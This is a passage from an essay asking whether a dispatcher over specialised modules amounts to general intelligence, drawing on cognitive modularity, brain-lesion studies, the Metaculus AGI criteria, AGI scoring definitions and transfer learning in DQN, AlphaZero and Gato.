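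The anthropologist Clark Barrett replied that a mind may not need a router. His *Enzymatic computation and cognitive modularity* compares modules to enzymes, the molecules that speed up chemical reactions in cells. Many kinds of enzyme float in the same fluid. Each has a shape that fits only certain molecules, and it acts on those when it comes into contact with them, so nothing has to sort the molecules beforehand. Mental modules could similarly share a common pool of information, each processing only what it can use and returning its results to the pool for others to work on. Barrett and Kurzban give the simpler example of the eyes and ears. Light and sound reach both, but the eyes respond only to light and the ears only to sound, so no router is needed.

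This seems a good answer to the claim that a wholly modular mind is impossible. *On the input problem for massive modularity* agrees that such a mind is possible, and adds that every theory of the mind, modular or not, faces the practical problem of getting information to the right process. But Barrett's design still depends on a match between inputs and modules. An eye responds to light because evolution gave it light-sensitive cells, but it is less clear what in a new kind of legal dispute would attract the right combination of modules.

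Combining the results of different modules is a further difficulty. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, points out that someone can think about thoughts, then horses, then a landslide, and then wonder what connects them. He suggests that language does the combining. Suppose one module represents a toy as in the corner to the right of a long wall, and another represents it as near a blue wall. The language system can join these into one sentence about a long blue wall. The person then says the sentence silently and "hears" it in imagination, which makes it available to all the modules, and they can use it to produce something new.

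Carruthers offers this as a sketch of how a modular mind might think flexibly, not as proof that the mind works this way. Some evidence from brain injury seems to conflict with his account. Blum and Blum (2023), in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness and Artificial General Intelligence*, cite research on people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language. They can still add and subtract, solve logic problems and think about what other people are thinking, so language is clearly not necessary for all complex thinking. But each of these tasks might need only one module, so Carruthers could still be right about thoughts that combine several.

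Blum and Blum also describe what they call the Conscious Turing Machine, which has no central dispatcher. They built on a theory by the neuroscientist Bernard Baars, who compared consciousness to a lit stage watched by a large audience of unconscious processes. Their machine might have ten million processors, roughly their figure for the number of columns of cells in the human cortex. Some processors have a speciality and others can acquire one. When a processor has a problem it can't solve, the machine works like this.

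1. The processor puts its request for help into a short message and gives it a weight according to its importance.
2. Every other processor also submits a message. The messages compete in pairs, and the winners go on to the next round.
3. The final winner enters a short-term memory that holds only one message, and the machine broadcasts it to every processor.
4. Any processor with relevant knowledge and spare time replies by entering a message in a later competition.

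Blum and Blum designed the competition so that a message's chance of winning is proportional to its weight, unlike an ordinary tennis tournament, where a good player may go out early because of an unlucky draw. Each round halves the number of messages, so ten million processors need only about 24 rounds. Over time, some processors form direct links and can communicate without a broadcast.

The design shows how a machine could get help from the right processor without any part having to identify that processor in advance. The task must still be recognised, but each processor now does this by determining whether it has anything useful to contribute. A processor that gives its own messages too much weight will waste the machine's time, so Blum and Blum have the processors learn the right weights from feedback. If no processor has the necessary skill, one of them has to acquire it, because a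 broadcast alone won't supply it. The Conscious Turing Machine is therefore a switch that learns, though it is a formal model, and its inventors say it is neither a brain nor an AGI.

### Brain injuries and test scores

The strongest evidence for specialised parts in the human mind comes from brain injuries that remove one ability and leave others almost untouched. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists people who can no longer recognise faces, see colour or perceive motion, and others who have lost complex grammar, though they are otherwise normal. The forum post *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* mentions a very rare condition in which people have trouble recognising objects but can still recognise faces. Face blindness alone could come from a general fault in object recognition, if faces are just harder to recognise than other objects. But a fault in a single recognition system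 would not produce both conditions.

These abilities belong mostly to perception and language, which Fodor had already accepted as modular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds little evidence of this kind for modules in reasoning. The brain areas involved also do not always have a single function. An area that responds to faces also responds to cars and birds, and Broca's area, which researchers once thought was only for producing speech, also helps people recognise and plan actions. Most sizeable areas of the cortex are involved in several kinds of task. A mind could still have separate functions that share the same tissue, much as two programs can run on one processor, but brain anatomy alone does not show that it does.

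The correlation between people's scores on different mental tests suggests that the parts of the mind have something in common. Some psychologists infer that a general mechanism contributes to all the scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another explanation, which is that specialised mechanisms may share components. A little arithmetic shows how this could work. Suppose a person's score on test i is

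X_i = S + U_i,

where S is the quality of a component that every test uses and U_i is the quality of the parts that only test i uses. Suppose that S and all the U's vary independently from person to person, and by the same amount. Half the variation in each score then comes from S, and the correlation between any two tests is 0.5. The shared component need not reason about anything. It could be a memory store, or simply the speed at which nerve cells work.

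So the correlations do not rule out a modular mind, but they are hard to reconcile with one whose modules share nothing, like the separately written programs in a simple switch.

Neuroscientists have looked for a shared component in the brain. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* describes the multiple-demand network, a set of regions at the front and towards the back of the brain that becomes active in tests of memory, attention, self-restraint and much else. The neuroscientist John Duncan has linked this network to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, as opposed to knowledge and skills already acquired.

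*Binet's Error* describes an old puzzle that Duncan's theory helps to explain. Many people believed that intelligence was located in the frontal lobes, yet patients with frontal damage often had normal IQ scores. Duncan pointed out that IQ tests partly measure acquired knowledge, which such damage may spare. He also devised a task in which people watch pairs of letters and digits appear in quick succession. They must read out letters from one side, ignore the digits, and change sides on a cue. Some people understand and remember these instructions but still don't follow them, which he calls goal neglect.

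*Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* compared 227 patients who had damage on one side of the brain with 165 healthy people. They all took Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, in which a person chooses the piece that completes a visual pattern. Only patients with frontal damage did worse than the healthy group, and those with damage on the right did worse than those with damage on the left. This is good evidence that some parts of the brain matter more than others for solving new problems. It is less consistent with a role for the whole multiple-demand network, which includes regions outside the frontal lobes.

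The network does not seem to explain every kind of competence either. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier findings that loss of fluid intelligence predicted how badly patients did on several standard laboratory tests of mental control, but not how they did on a more lifelike task. Somebody can therefore keep the ability to solve abstract puzzles and still have trouble organising everyday activities.

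On one account, the network selects and assembles the mental operations needed for each stage of a task. The dispatcher of a switch would have to do something similar for tasks that combine skills in new ways. If this account is correct, the human mind does have something that selects among specialised parts, but much of what people call intelligence is in the selector. The parity argument leaves this out by referring only to "something that selects", a description that fits both a text matcher and a human frontal lobe.

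### Modules that grow out of experience

Either genes or a general learning process might have built the specialised areas of an adult brain. Jacob Cannell argues in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* that learning built them. He proposes that people are born with a general learning system, a reward system, a rough layout and a small set of simple circuits, and that they learn almost everything else.

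His best-known evidence is a ferret experiment that Sharma and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2000. They redirected the nerve pathways from the eyes so that visual signals went to the part of the cortex that normally processes sound. That area developed the kind of pattern detectors found in visual cortex, and the animals could use it to see, although not as well as with normal visual cortex. The type of signal an area receives therefore strongly affects what it comes to do.

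Studies of blind people support the same conclusion. Some blind people navigate by making clicks and listening to the echoes. In 2011, Thaler and colleagues scanned the brains of people with this skill and found that they processed the echoes mainly with areas that sighted people use for vision. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* reports that in people born blind, the visual cortex can also take part in reading braille and hearing words. Evolution is very unlikely to have prepared part of the visual cortex for braille, which is about two centuries old.

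Cannell thinks the brain learns its routing as well. He suggests that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, act rather like a computer's central processor, learning to direct information between areas of the cortex.

These results count against the view that each area of the cortex can do only one job, but they don't show that the brain starts out nearly blank. The same areas develop in much the same places in almost everybody, as Cannell acknowledges, and the ferrets' rewired cortex worked less well than normal visual cortex. He attributes that partly to the crude surgery, but it could also mean that visual cortex has some built-in advantage for seeing.

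Research on infants shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. At six months, babies can tell monkey faces apart about as well as human faces. By nine months, they are better with human faces. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* treats this narrowing as evidence against a general system for recognising things. But we would also expect it from a learning system that had seen many human faces and hardly any monkey faces. Either way, experience has helped make the module more specialised.

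The parity argument depends heavily on where the modules come from. If experience shapes them, a person is at most an example of a learning switch, which does not support the case for the fixed switch that the basic objection is about.

### What one module contributes to the next

This disagreement came up in a 2012 online discussion about driverless cars. One participant thought AGI was more likely to come from broadening a working driverless car than from an academic project. Another said that narrow systems do not lend themselves to gradual improvement, and someone answered that engineers could add a module for each new problem and a supervisor to choose between modules. A sceptic replied that even after adding modules for walking, stacking small objects and playing the guitar, the engineers would have to write another before anyone could talk to the machine, and the driving module would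 not help them write it.

A defender of modules answered that human intelligence had evolved in exactly this way, from a fish's brain with modules haphazardly attached. Someone objected that evolution works differently from engineers and had taken three million years. The defender replied that there was still no evidence that general intelligence was anything more than a large collection of specialised parts.

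The sceptic had the stronger argument about independently written programs, because a driving program with its own map and steering controls contains almost nothing that a conversation program could use. The defender had a point too, because a long history of added parts can apparently lead to general intelligence. But evolution rarely adds a part unrelated to the rest. It alters what is already there, and the result often has several uses. Barrett and Kurzban suggest that driving may use an old system for avoiding collisions, and that reading may use systems that evolved to identify tools or animals. A brain can use an old part for a new problem, which a collection of sealed programs cannot do.

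Chess is the clearest case, because the game is far too recent for natural selection to have produced a chess module, and nobody builds one into a child's mind. Barrett and Kurzban reply that a module can handle things that did not exist when it evolved, provided they have the right form. The immune system, for example, can fight germs that no ancestor ever met because it can combine its components in a vast number of ways. They suggest that playing chess may similarly use systems that people evolved for outwitting each other.

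This may explain why humans can learn chess, but evolution did not supply the ability to play it ready-made. No inherited system contains the way a knight moves or the reasons for castling early, so players have to learn these things from other people, from books and from their own games. Someone who has never heard of chess can learn the rules in an afternoon and keep improving for years. A fixed switch can play chess only if a programmer has written a chess module for it, and without one it will report "unknown task" however many games it is given.

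## Requiring a single unified system

The simplest way to repair a task list is to require one system to do everything on it. Anthony (2020) did this in a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (originally *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*). The question requires "a single unified software system" that can do four things.

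- Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots.
- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.
- Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and after training on fewer than ten SAT exams.
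- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

Under the rules, a system is "unified" if it is integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem, or report its progress and identify objects while it plays the game. The rules describe this requirement as a way to exclude anything "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above", and not really as an extra test of introspection.

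The clause requires the system to be unified and gives examples of behaviour that should show that it is, but a builder who has read the rules can produce that behaviour without unifying the system. The SAT program could print its working, and a commentary program could read the positions of the keys and skulls from the game and describe them in sentences. The system would still be a switch, with two more modules for two tasks known in advance.

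Metaculus leaves such cases to human judgement. A credible statement from the developers can settle the question without a demonstration, and if people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote on it. The wording also leaves them some discretion, because it excludes only parts specialised for tasks like those on the list. A system with a separate part for vision, as the human brain has, could qualify.

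### One network, several tasks

The clause caused a disagreement on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026. In *AI Risk timelines*, Colbourn (2026) had argued that there was a 10% chance of AGI that year. A commenter, fergusq, objected that the forecasts behind this figure, including Metaculus's, mostly concerned narrow tasks. Colbourn answered that a single unified system had to do all of them without being trained specifically for only those tasks, so it would implicitly be general enough to do many others.

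fergusq pointed out that the rules do not mention such training. Somebody could take GPT-5 and train it further on SAT problems, Winograd questions and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The same numerical weights would handle all three, so nobody could find a separate game-playing part, and the system could also explain its answers. It need not be any better at unrelated tasks, and might be worse. Colbourn accepted the point, but noted that nobody seemed to be doing this.

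The example is not ideal, because GPT-5 could already do many things before the extra training. It also leaves out the Turing test, in which a judge can raise any subject. But fergusq's argument works better with a small network trained from scratch on the other three tasks. That network would be a single unified system, yet it couldn't translate a letter. A rule against separate parts therefore excludes only one way of building a narrow system.

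The Metaculus question is still open, and its median forecast has moved both later and earlier. The median was 17 October 2027 in late October 2025, 23 June 2028 in June 2026, and 3 September 2027 in late October 2026, by which time about 1,800 people had made forecasts. The middle half of that last distribution ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029, so the start of the range had already passed. A past date is still possible because the question resolves to the date on which somebody first publicly described the successful system, even if the judges accept it later. Some forecasters may also have neglected to update their forecasts.

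Blockchain News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* reports a count by Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, in which only the Atari game remains. He credits GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd questions and GPT-4 with the SAT. The unity clause does not allow combining results from different models. A newer model could probably pass all three tests, but someone has to run them all on that model.

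General models have also become much better at long video games. According to *hurtling through 2026* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps over several months, and Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours. Neither game is the one on the list, but these results make it less likely that a builder would need a special game-playing module.

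### Scoring abilities and switching off the tools

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, try to deal with the problem through their choice of tests. They define an AGI as a system that has at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult and is at least as good at each. They take ten broad abilities from a theory of human intelligence, give each a weight of 10%, and describe tasks that test it. A system that can do all the tasks scores 100%.

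| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed only these two models in August 2026.

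The idea from Hendrycks and colleagues most relevant to the switch is "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model that cannot form lasting memories can reread an enormous amount of text each time it answers, and one that recalls facts unreliably can look them up with a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues think such workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality. They therefore disable external tools where these would hide the weakness being tested, as in the tasks on long-term memory.

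"A Definition of AGI" does not object to modules. It suggests that a long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. Its 57% score for GPT-5 comes from testing in "Auto" mode, in which a router chooses between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at greater length.

A switch with a good program for each ability can still score well when tools are disabled. The total is a weighted sum, so a good mathematics program adds its 10% whether or not it is connected to the speech recognition program, and taking a tool away would not expose a weakness in mathematics. Some tasks, such as following a film, are harder to divide up because they require sight, hearing and memory together, but the sum gives no extra credit for abilities that work together.

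*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) leaves the tools alone and changes the scoring, so that strengths cannot make up for weaknesses so easily. It replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

M_p = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the scores on the n abilities, each from 0 to 1. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which gives the totals in the table. Low scores count for more as p falls. At p = 0.5 GPT-5 gets about 49% and GPT-4 about 15%. As p approaches zero, the result approaches zero if any score is zero, as GPT-5's is for long-term memory. The final measure is the area under the curve of the result plotted against p.

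This is a sensible way to expose a system with large gaps in its abilities. But a switch with ten unconnected modules that each score 0.8 gets 0.8 for every value of p. The formula favors similar scores across tasks but, like scoring a system by its worst task, doesn't test whether the modules are connected.

### Minds with separable parts

A critic on LessWrong had the opposite worry, that the definition would exclude some systems that deserve to pass. The critic's example was the tines, wolf-like creatures in Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. One tine alone is about as clever as a wolf, but four or five together exchange thoughts by high-pitched sound and form a single person who can hold a conversation. An artificial mind might similarly consist of parts that are intelligent only together, and an examiner who switched some of them off would no longer be testing the same mind.

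Such a mind would not necessarily fail under the definition, because the examiner disables external tools rather than parts of the candidate. But the two can be hard to tell apart. If one member of the pack did all the remembering, an examiner might call it an external memory and remove it. The critic also asks why writing out a chain of reasoning before answering doesn't count as a contortion, since it uses skill with language to make up for weakness in logic. GPT-5 would have reasoned this way for some of its answers.

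Hendrycks and colleagues distrust very long inputs as a substitute for memory because such inputs are inefficient and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If they are right, an examiner could expose this weakness by setting a task that lasts several weeks, even with every tool switched on. If the system succeeded anyway, it would be hard to say what weakness the tool had been hiding.

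Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, accepts systems with separable parts more readily. He does not rule out that a general agent might be "nothing but a scheduler for a collection of specialized agents". The scheduler recognises the task and finds the best specialist. He thinks it does not matter whether the intelligence is in the scheduler or the specialists, because the system as a whole shows general intelligence.

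This is a good answer to anyone who rejects a system only because no single part of it is intelligent. It does not show that a fixed switch is generally intelligent, because Majeed expects a general agent to match people in almost every domain with almost no further changes or retraining. His scheduler would need specialists for nearly everything, or some way to handle tasks for which it had no specialist.

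### Routers, chess engines and teams of agents

Most people who use AI today use products with several parts, so a rule requiring unity has to apply sensibly to them. The router behind GPT-5's "Auto" mode chooses between two models, largely by how much thought a question seems to need. Both models can attempt almost any question, so the router only superficially resembles a dispatcher for special-purpose programs.

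An examiner with access to the parts can check for this by running each one alone on the whole test. In the made-up switch that scored 0.83 on chess, bridge and translation, the chess program alone would score 0.45, the bridge program 0.24 and the translation program 0.14. These scores add up to 0.83 because the programs have no abilities in common. Two general models might score 0.70 and 0.80 alone and 0.83 with a router, so the combined system would lose little if either model failed. A rule against routers would treat the two cases alike, although only the first is the kind of collection the objection describes.

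A language model that calls a chess engine is closer to the kind of system the objection describes. It passes any chess position it is given to the engine and reports the engine's move. In ordinary chess, the model is acting as a dispatcher and the engine as a module, so a high rating is evidence about the engine. The model might still contain a great deal of knowledge about other subjects, but its chess score isn't evidence either way.

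The examiner can learn more by changing the game, for example by forbidding knights to jump over other pieces. A fixed switch would still send chess positions to the engine and would sometimes make an illegal move. A more capable model would stop using the engine because it no longer applies, and might play the game itself, probably less well, or write a new program for it. Both systems have the same two parts, so a diagram of the parts would not distinguish them.

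Teams of agents are the hardest case for a literal reading of "single system". A harness can start several copies of a model, give them separate jobs and combine the results. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial in which a system by FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, was asked how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subagents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it gave a probability of 7%. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that some of the best forecasting systems even combine models from different companies and have them investigate parts of a question, then debate the answer.

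A system that combines several companies' models in one harness is cobbled together in the ordinary sense, but each part is a general model that could be given a different task. The harness also seems to add a limited amount of skill. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models without these special harnesses are only about six months behind the specialised systems. We would expect a much larger gap if most of the skill were in the harness.

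The gap can be large on other tests. In ARC-AGI-3, a system has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard harness and, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that rival developers cannot use this adapter, which makes it hard to compare companies.

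In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, 吴 (2026) treats both scores as real, with the lower one closer to what the model can do alone and the higher one belonging to a complete, specially optimised system. That seems right, but it does not make the complete system a big switch. Keeping earlier reasoning is more like letting an exam candidate keep their notes than giving them a program for each puzzle. An examiner should report which harness produced a score and ask whether it contains anything made for the test's tasks.

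### Inspecting the parts and probing the whole

Counting parts is a poor way to apply the unity rule. Sanghi and Dowe's IQ program was a single piece of software, but it was a switch. A single neural network can also contain a dispatcher, as mixture-of-experts networks do, and the human brain has many specialised areas. It is more useful to inspect what the parts are for. If the code includes one routine for Winograd questions and another for SAT algebra, the examiner knows where the score came from. A large neural network may have no such labelled routines, and companies often do not let outsiders inspect their systems.

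A tester can probe a system's behaviour without seeing its code, but some probes are much better than others. Asking for an explanation is one of the weaker ones. The number-series routine in Sanghi and Dowe's program works by finding a familiar pattern, so an extra line of code could make it print "add the previous two numbers and then two". People, by contrast, usually can't explain how they recognise a face.

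Questions about a game during play are harder for a fixed switch to handle, because the game program receives the screen but can't use language, and the conversation program doesn't receive the screen. The builders can fix this by adding a commentary module if they know which game and what sort of questions to expect. Preparing for a question that draws on something outside the game would be harder, such as whether the object the player just picked up could help light a campfire.

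The most revealing tests give the system information in one task and require it in another. One of the memory tasks in Hendrycks and colleagues requires the system to format a balance sheet to match a new standard discussed earlier in the week. In a fixed switch, the conversation program receives the information about the standard, but the spreadsheet program has to apply it. With 20 programs, there are 380 such pairings, counting each direction separately, and the builders would need to foresee what information each might involve. A shared memory would give the spreadsheet program access to the discussion, but the program can follow only the kinds of instruction its programmers allowed for.

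A system might fail this probe because its parts do not share information or because it has forgotten the conversation. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, so it might get the balance sheet wrong a few days later just from forgetting. The examiner can separate the two explanations by giving the information and the task in the same session. A system that still cannot use the information probably has parts that do not share it.

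Passing is also limited evidence of general intelligence. The examiner has to choose the combinations of tasks after the system is finished, because otherwise the builders can treat each combination as one more task to program. Even then, a small network trained on algebra, pronouns and one video game might share information freely among the three and still be unable to translate a letter.

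## What changes when each module learns

A defender of task lists can also give up the hand-written switch and argue for one in which every case calls a program that learns. A hand-written chess program plays well because its programmers understood chess. If a program starts with only the rules and improves by practising, nobody has written the skill down for it, and the system seems to deserve the credit. A switch made entirely of such programs would have acquired its skills much as people do.

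The best example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). It was given the rules of chess, began with random moves and learned by playing against itself. After four hours of training on more than 5,000 specialised chips, it was stronger than Stockfish, a champion program with extensive hand-coded chess knowledge. It also independently discovered the twelve openings most popular with human players.

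Pell doubted that two novice programs could teach each other what a passed pawn is worth. AlphaZero started as a novice and learned by playing itself, yet it lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish, which would be very hard for a program that misjudged passed pawns. Pell also complained that good play often shows how well the researcher has analysed the game, but this doesn't apply to AlphaZero. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) presents the move from hand-written game knowledge to programs that teach themselves as progress towards "somewhat more general intelligence".

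This is a good answer to the claim that programmers must have supplied the skill. Its implications for tasks outside the list are less clear, because there are several ways to add learning to a switch, and they handle new tasks very differently.

### Four designs

- Frozen modules: the builders train a module for each task and stop the training before the test.
- Modules that keep learning: each module goes on improving at its own task while in use.
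- Copies of one learner: every module begins as the same learning program, and practice at its own task makes it a specialist.
- Modules that share: what the system learns on one task is available for the others, for example because a single network does them all.

The designs can overlap. For instance, builders can copy one learner into every module, train the copies and then freeze them.

Suppose a switch has a good chess module, and an examiner makes three changes. The examiner first starts the pieces on unusual squares, then has captured pieces change sides and return to the board, and finally introduces a newly invented card game.

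| Design | Unusual starting squares | Captured pieces change sides | New card game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen modules | Plays well if training covered similar positions | Plays as if the old rules applied | Has no module |
| Modules that keep learning | Improves with practice | Adapts if the module can represent the new moves | Has no module |
| Copies of one learner | Improves only if the copy is still learning | May need a fresh copy, which starts from nothing | A fresh copy starts from nothing |
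| Modules that share | Improves with practice and may draw on other games | Can keep whatever still applies | Starts with help, or interference, from earlier tasks |

If the modules are frozen before the test, the switch is fixed during the test, and its earlier learning makes no difference to what it can do with the card game.

A network whose outputs cover only ordinary chess moves could not learn the change to captures through practice alone, because it has no output for putting a captured piece back on the board. Somebody would have to change the network first. Japanese chess, or shogi, has a rule like this, and Silver and colleagues wrote a separate way of representing the moves for each game.

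### One algorithm, many networks

DeepMind's earlier work on video games is a clear case of copying one learner. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) applied a single learning program to 49 games for the Atari 2600, an old home console. The program received the screen image, the score, the number of lives left and the number of available actions, but no information about what each action did.

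Its neural network estimates how many points will follow from each possible action. Call this estimate Q(s, a), where s stands for the recent screens and a for the action. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries one at random. It then earns some number of points, r, and sees a new screen, s′. Training moves the old estimate towards

r + 0.99 · max Q(s′, a′).

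The second term is the estimated value of the best next action, a′, slightly reduced because those points lie in the future. The rule doesn't refer to any particular game. Mnih and colleagues chose the program's settings by testing them on five games, then used the same settings for the other 44. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional games tester scores 100, the program scored above 75 on 29 of the 49 games.

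However, each network was trained on only one game. Anyone could turn the 49 networks into an ordinary switch, with the same scores, by adding a dispatcher that recognises the game from its opening screen. A fiftieth game would need a new network. The same program could train it without a redesign, but the existing networks, such as those for *Pong* and *Breakout*, would contribute nothing.

Success would not be certain either. The program did worst on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game Metaculus later put on its list, where a player has to plan much further ahead.

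Each network trained on 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play, which is roughly 450 times the two hours or so that the human tester practised each game. This ratio exaggerates the difference in learning ability, because the tester already knew what balls, walls and ladders were, and probably knew a great deal about video games. But it does show how much practice a network needed when it started with no prior knowledge.

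Small changes to a game can undo much of the benefit of this training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) simplified Atari games and tested agents trained on the originals. The agents' performance dropped sharply across several learning algorithms and network designs, while people's did not. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents had relied on shortcuts that worked only in the original games. Because the agents could not practise the simplified versions first, the experiment is good evidence about frozen modules but little evidence of how fast a module that kept learning would recover.

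AlphaZero follows the same pattern as the Atari program. Silver and colleagues used one algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, with nearly identical settings, but trained a separate network for each game from random starting values. In each game it overtook an earlier champion program, after four hours of training in chess, less than two in shogi and eight in Go. A person who plays chess well would bring some useful ideas to shogi, such as looking for moves that attack two pieces at once, but AlphaZero's shogi network used nothing the chess network had learned.

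The learning algorithms in these experiments were fairly general, since each could master several games without a new design. But the networks they trained were specialists, so a test given only to those networks would measure specialized skills.

### One network, 604 tasks

DeepMind later trained one network to do many different tasks. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, which used the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. The researchers turned words, pieces of images, button presses and arm movements into one sequence of numbers, and trained the network to predict the words and actions in it. Gato learned mostly by imitation. For the games and control tasks, it trained on recordings of specialist agents that had already learned the skills. During the tests, the researchers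 usually showed it part of a successful attempt to indicate which task it faced.

On more than 450 of its 604 tasks, Gato got at least halfway from random play to the specialist's score. The tasks were less varied than their number suggests, since 254 came from one set of simulated 3D environments, but a single network still did what would normally have needed many.

Sharing one network among many tasks appears to have made Gato worse at Atari. Reed and colleagues trained another network of the same design and size on Atari games alone, and it beat the average human score on 44 games, while Gato matched or beat it on 23. The other tasks may have interfered with Atari, or Gato may have done worse because Atari made up only about a fifth of its training data and it had to fit every task into the same number of weights. Reed and colleagues had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot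 in real time, and they thought a larger version might do better.

"A Generalist Agent" tested whether earlier learning helped with new tasks. The researchers removed four tasks from the training data, trained smaller versions of Gato on different mixtures of the rest, and then gave each version a limited number of demonstrations of the four missing tasks.

- For swinging up a pole on a cart, training on everything worked best. Training on only text and images gave no benefit.
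- For a robot assembly task, training on everything again worked best, but training on only text and images made the result worse than starting from scratch.
- For collecting apples in a 3D environment, training on similar environments was enough by itself, and text and images also helped.
- For the Atari game *Boxing*, a network that started from scratch seemed to beat every version with earlier training.

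Reed and colleagues suggest that *Boxing* looked too different from the other data for anything to carry over. Overall, the results show that sharing a network allows transfer, where learning one task improves performance on another, but does not guarantee it.

The most striking success was with the robot arm. In all of Gato's earlier block-stacking data, the robot put a red block on a blue one. Reed and colleagues collected 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took two hours and 45 minutes, and trained Gato further on them. It then succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts. The arm and the type of movement stayed the same, so this is strong evidence of transfer between closely related tasks, but much weaker evidence of transfer to a task with nothing so similar in the training data.

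### A small transfer table

The argument for sharing knowledge between modules is that many tasks depend on the same facts. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) recommends that an agent learn reusable knowledge about objects, physics and the effects of actions, instead of a separate model for each task. An examiner can test for this by checking whether practice at one task changes how well the system learns another.

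The table shows a made-up learner's score, from 0 to 1, after ten hours of practice at chess, shogi or translation. In some cases, the learner had already practiced one of the other two.

| Earlier practice | Chess | Shogi | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Chess | – | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Shogi | 0.58 | – | 0.57 |
| Translation | 0.50 | 0.38 | – |

The transfer from task A to task B is

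t(A→B) = score on B after practising A − score on B with no earlier practice.

Training on chess raises the shogi score by 0.15, and training on shogi raises the chess score by 0.08. Training on shogi also lowers the translation score by 0.03. With isolated learners, such as separate copies of AlphaZero, every row would repeat the top one and all six transfers would be zero. With enough practice, both systems might still score 0.9 on all three tasks, which would make them identical on a task list.

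The examiner should also retest the old task. A shared network that scored 0.50 at chess might drop to 0.35 after learning shogi, because the new training has overwritten some of the weights it used for chess. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. An isolated chess module would stay at 0.50, so isolation has an advantage as well as a drawback.

*Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano, 2024) describes a system that freezes its existing modules and adds another whenever a new task arrives. The new module receives the action each older module would take in the current situation, and learns whether to copy one of them, combine several or produce its own. Freezing prevents forgetting, and the older modules can still help with later tasks. In tests with robot arms and video games, this produced more transfer than other methods.

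Their system is a collection of modules, yet its transfer table would not be all zeros. Someone has to tell it when a new task begins, however, and it assumes that the tasks have the same possible actions and similar inputs, so it would not help apply what was learned in chess to translation.

Real transfer can be as one-sided as in the made-up table. *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (2026) reports pairs of conversational games in which practice at one helped with the other but not the reverse. It also found that training on each of the two roles in the word-guessing game Taboo changed a network's weights in similar ways, yet practising one role did not help with the other. An examiner therefore has to measure transfer, because it can't be reliably inferred from how similar two tasks look or even from how similarly they change the network.

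Some of the evidence is harder to interpret. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models by having them play competitive games against themselves, and compared the kinds of reasoning they used in games and in mathematics. The models worked through problems case by case about equally often in both (72% and 71%), but their use of expected-value calculations fell from 78% in games to 28% in mathematics. Part of that fall is probably not a failure to transfer, because most mathematics problems do not call for an expected value.

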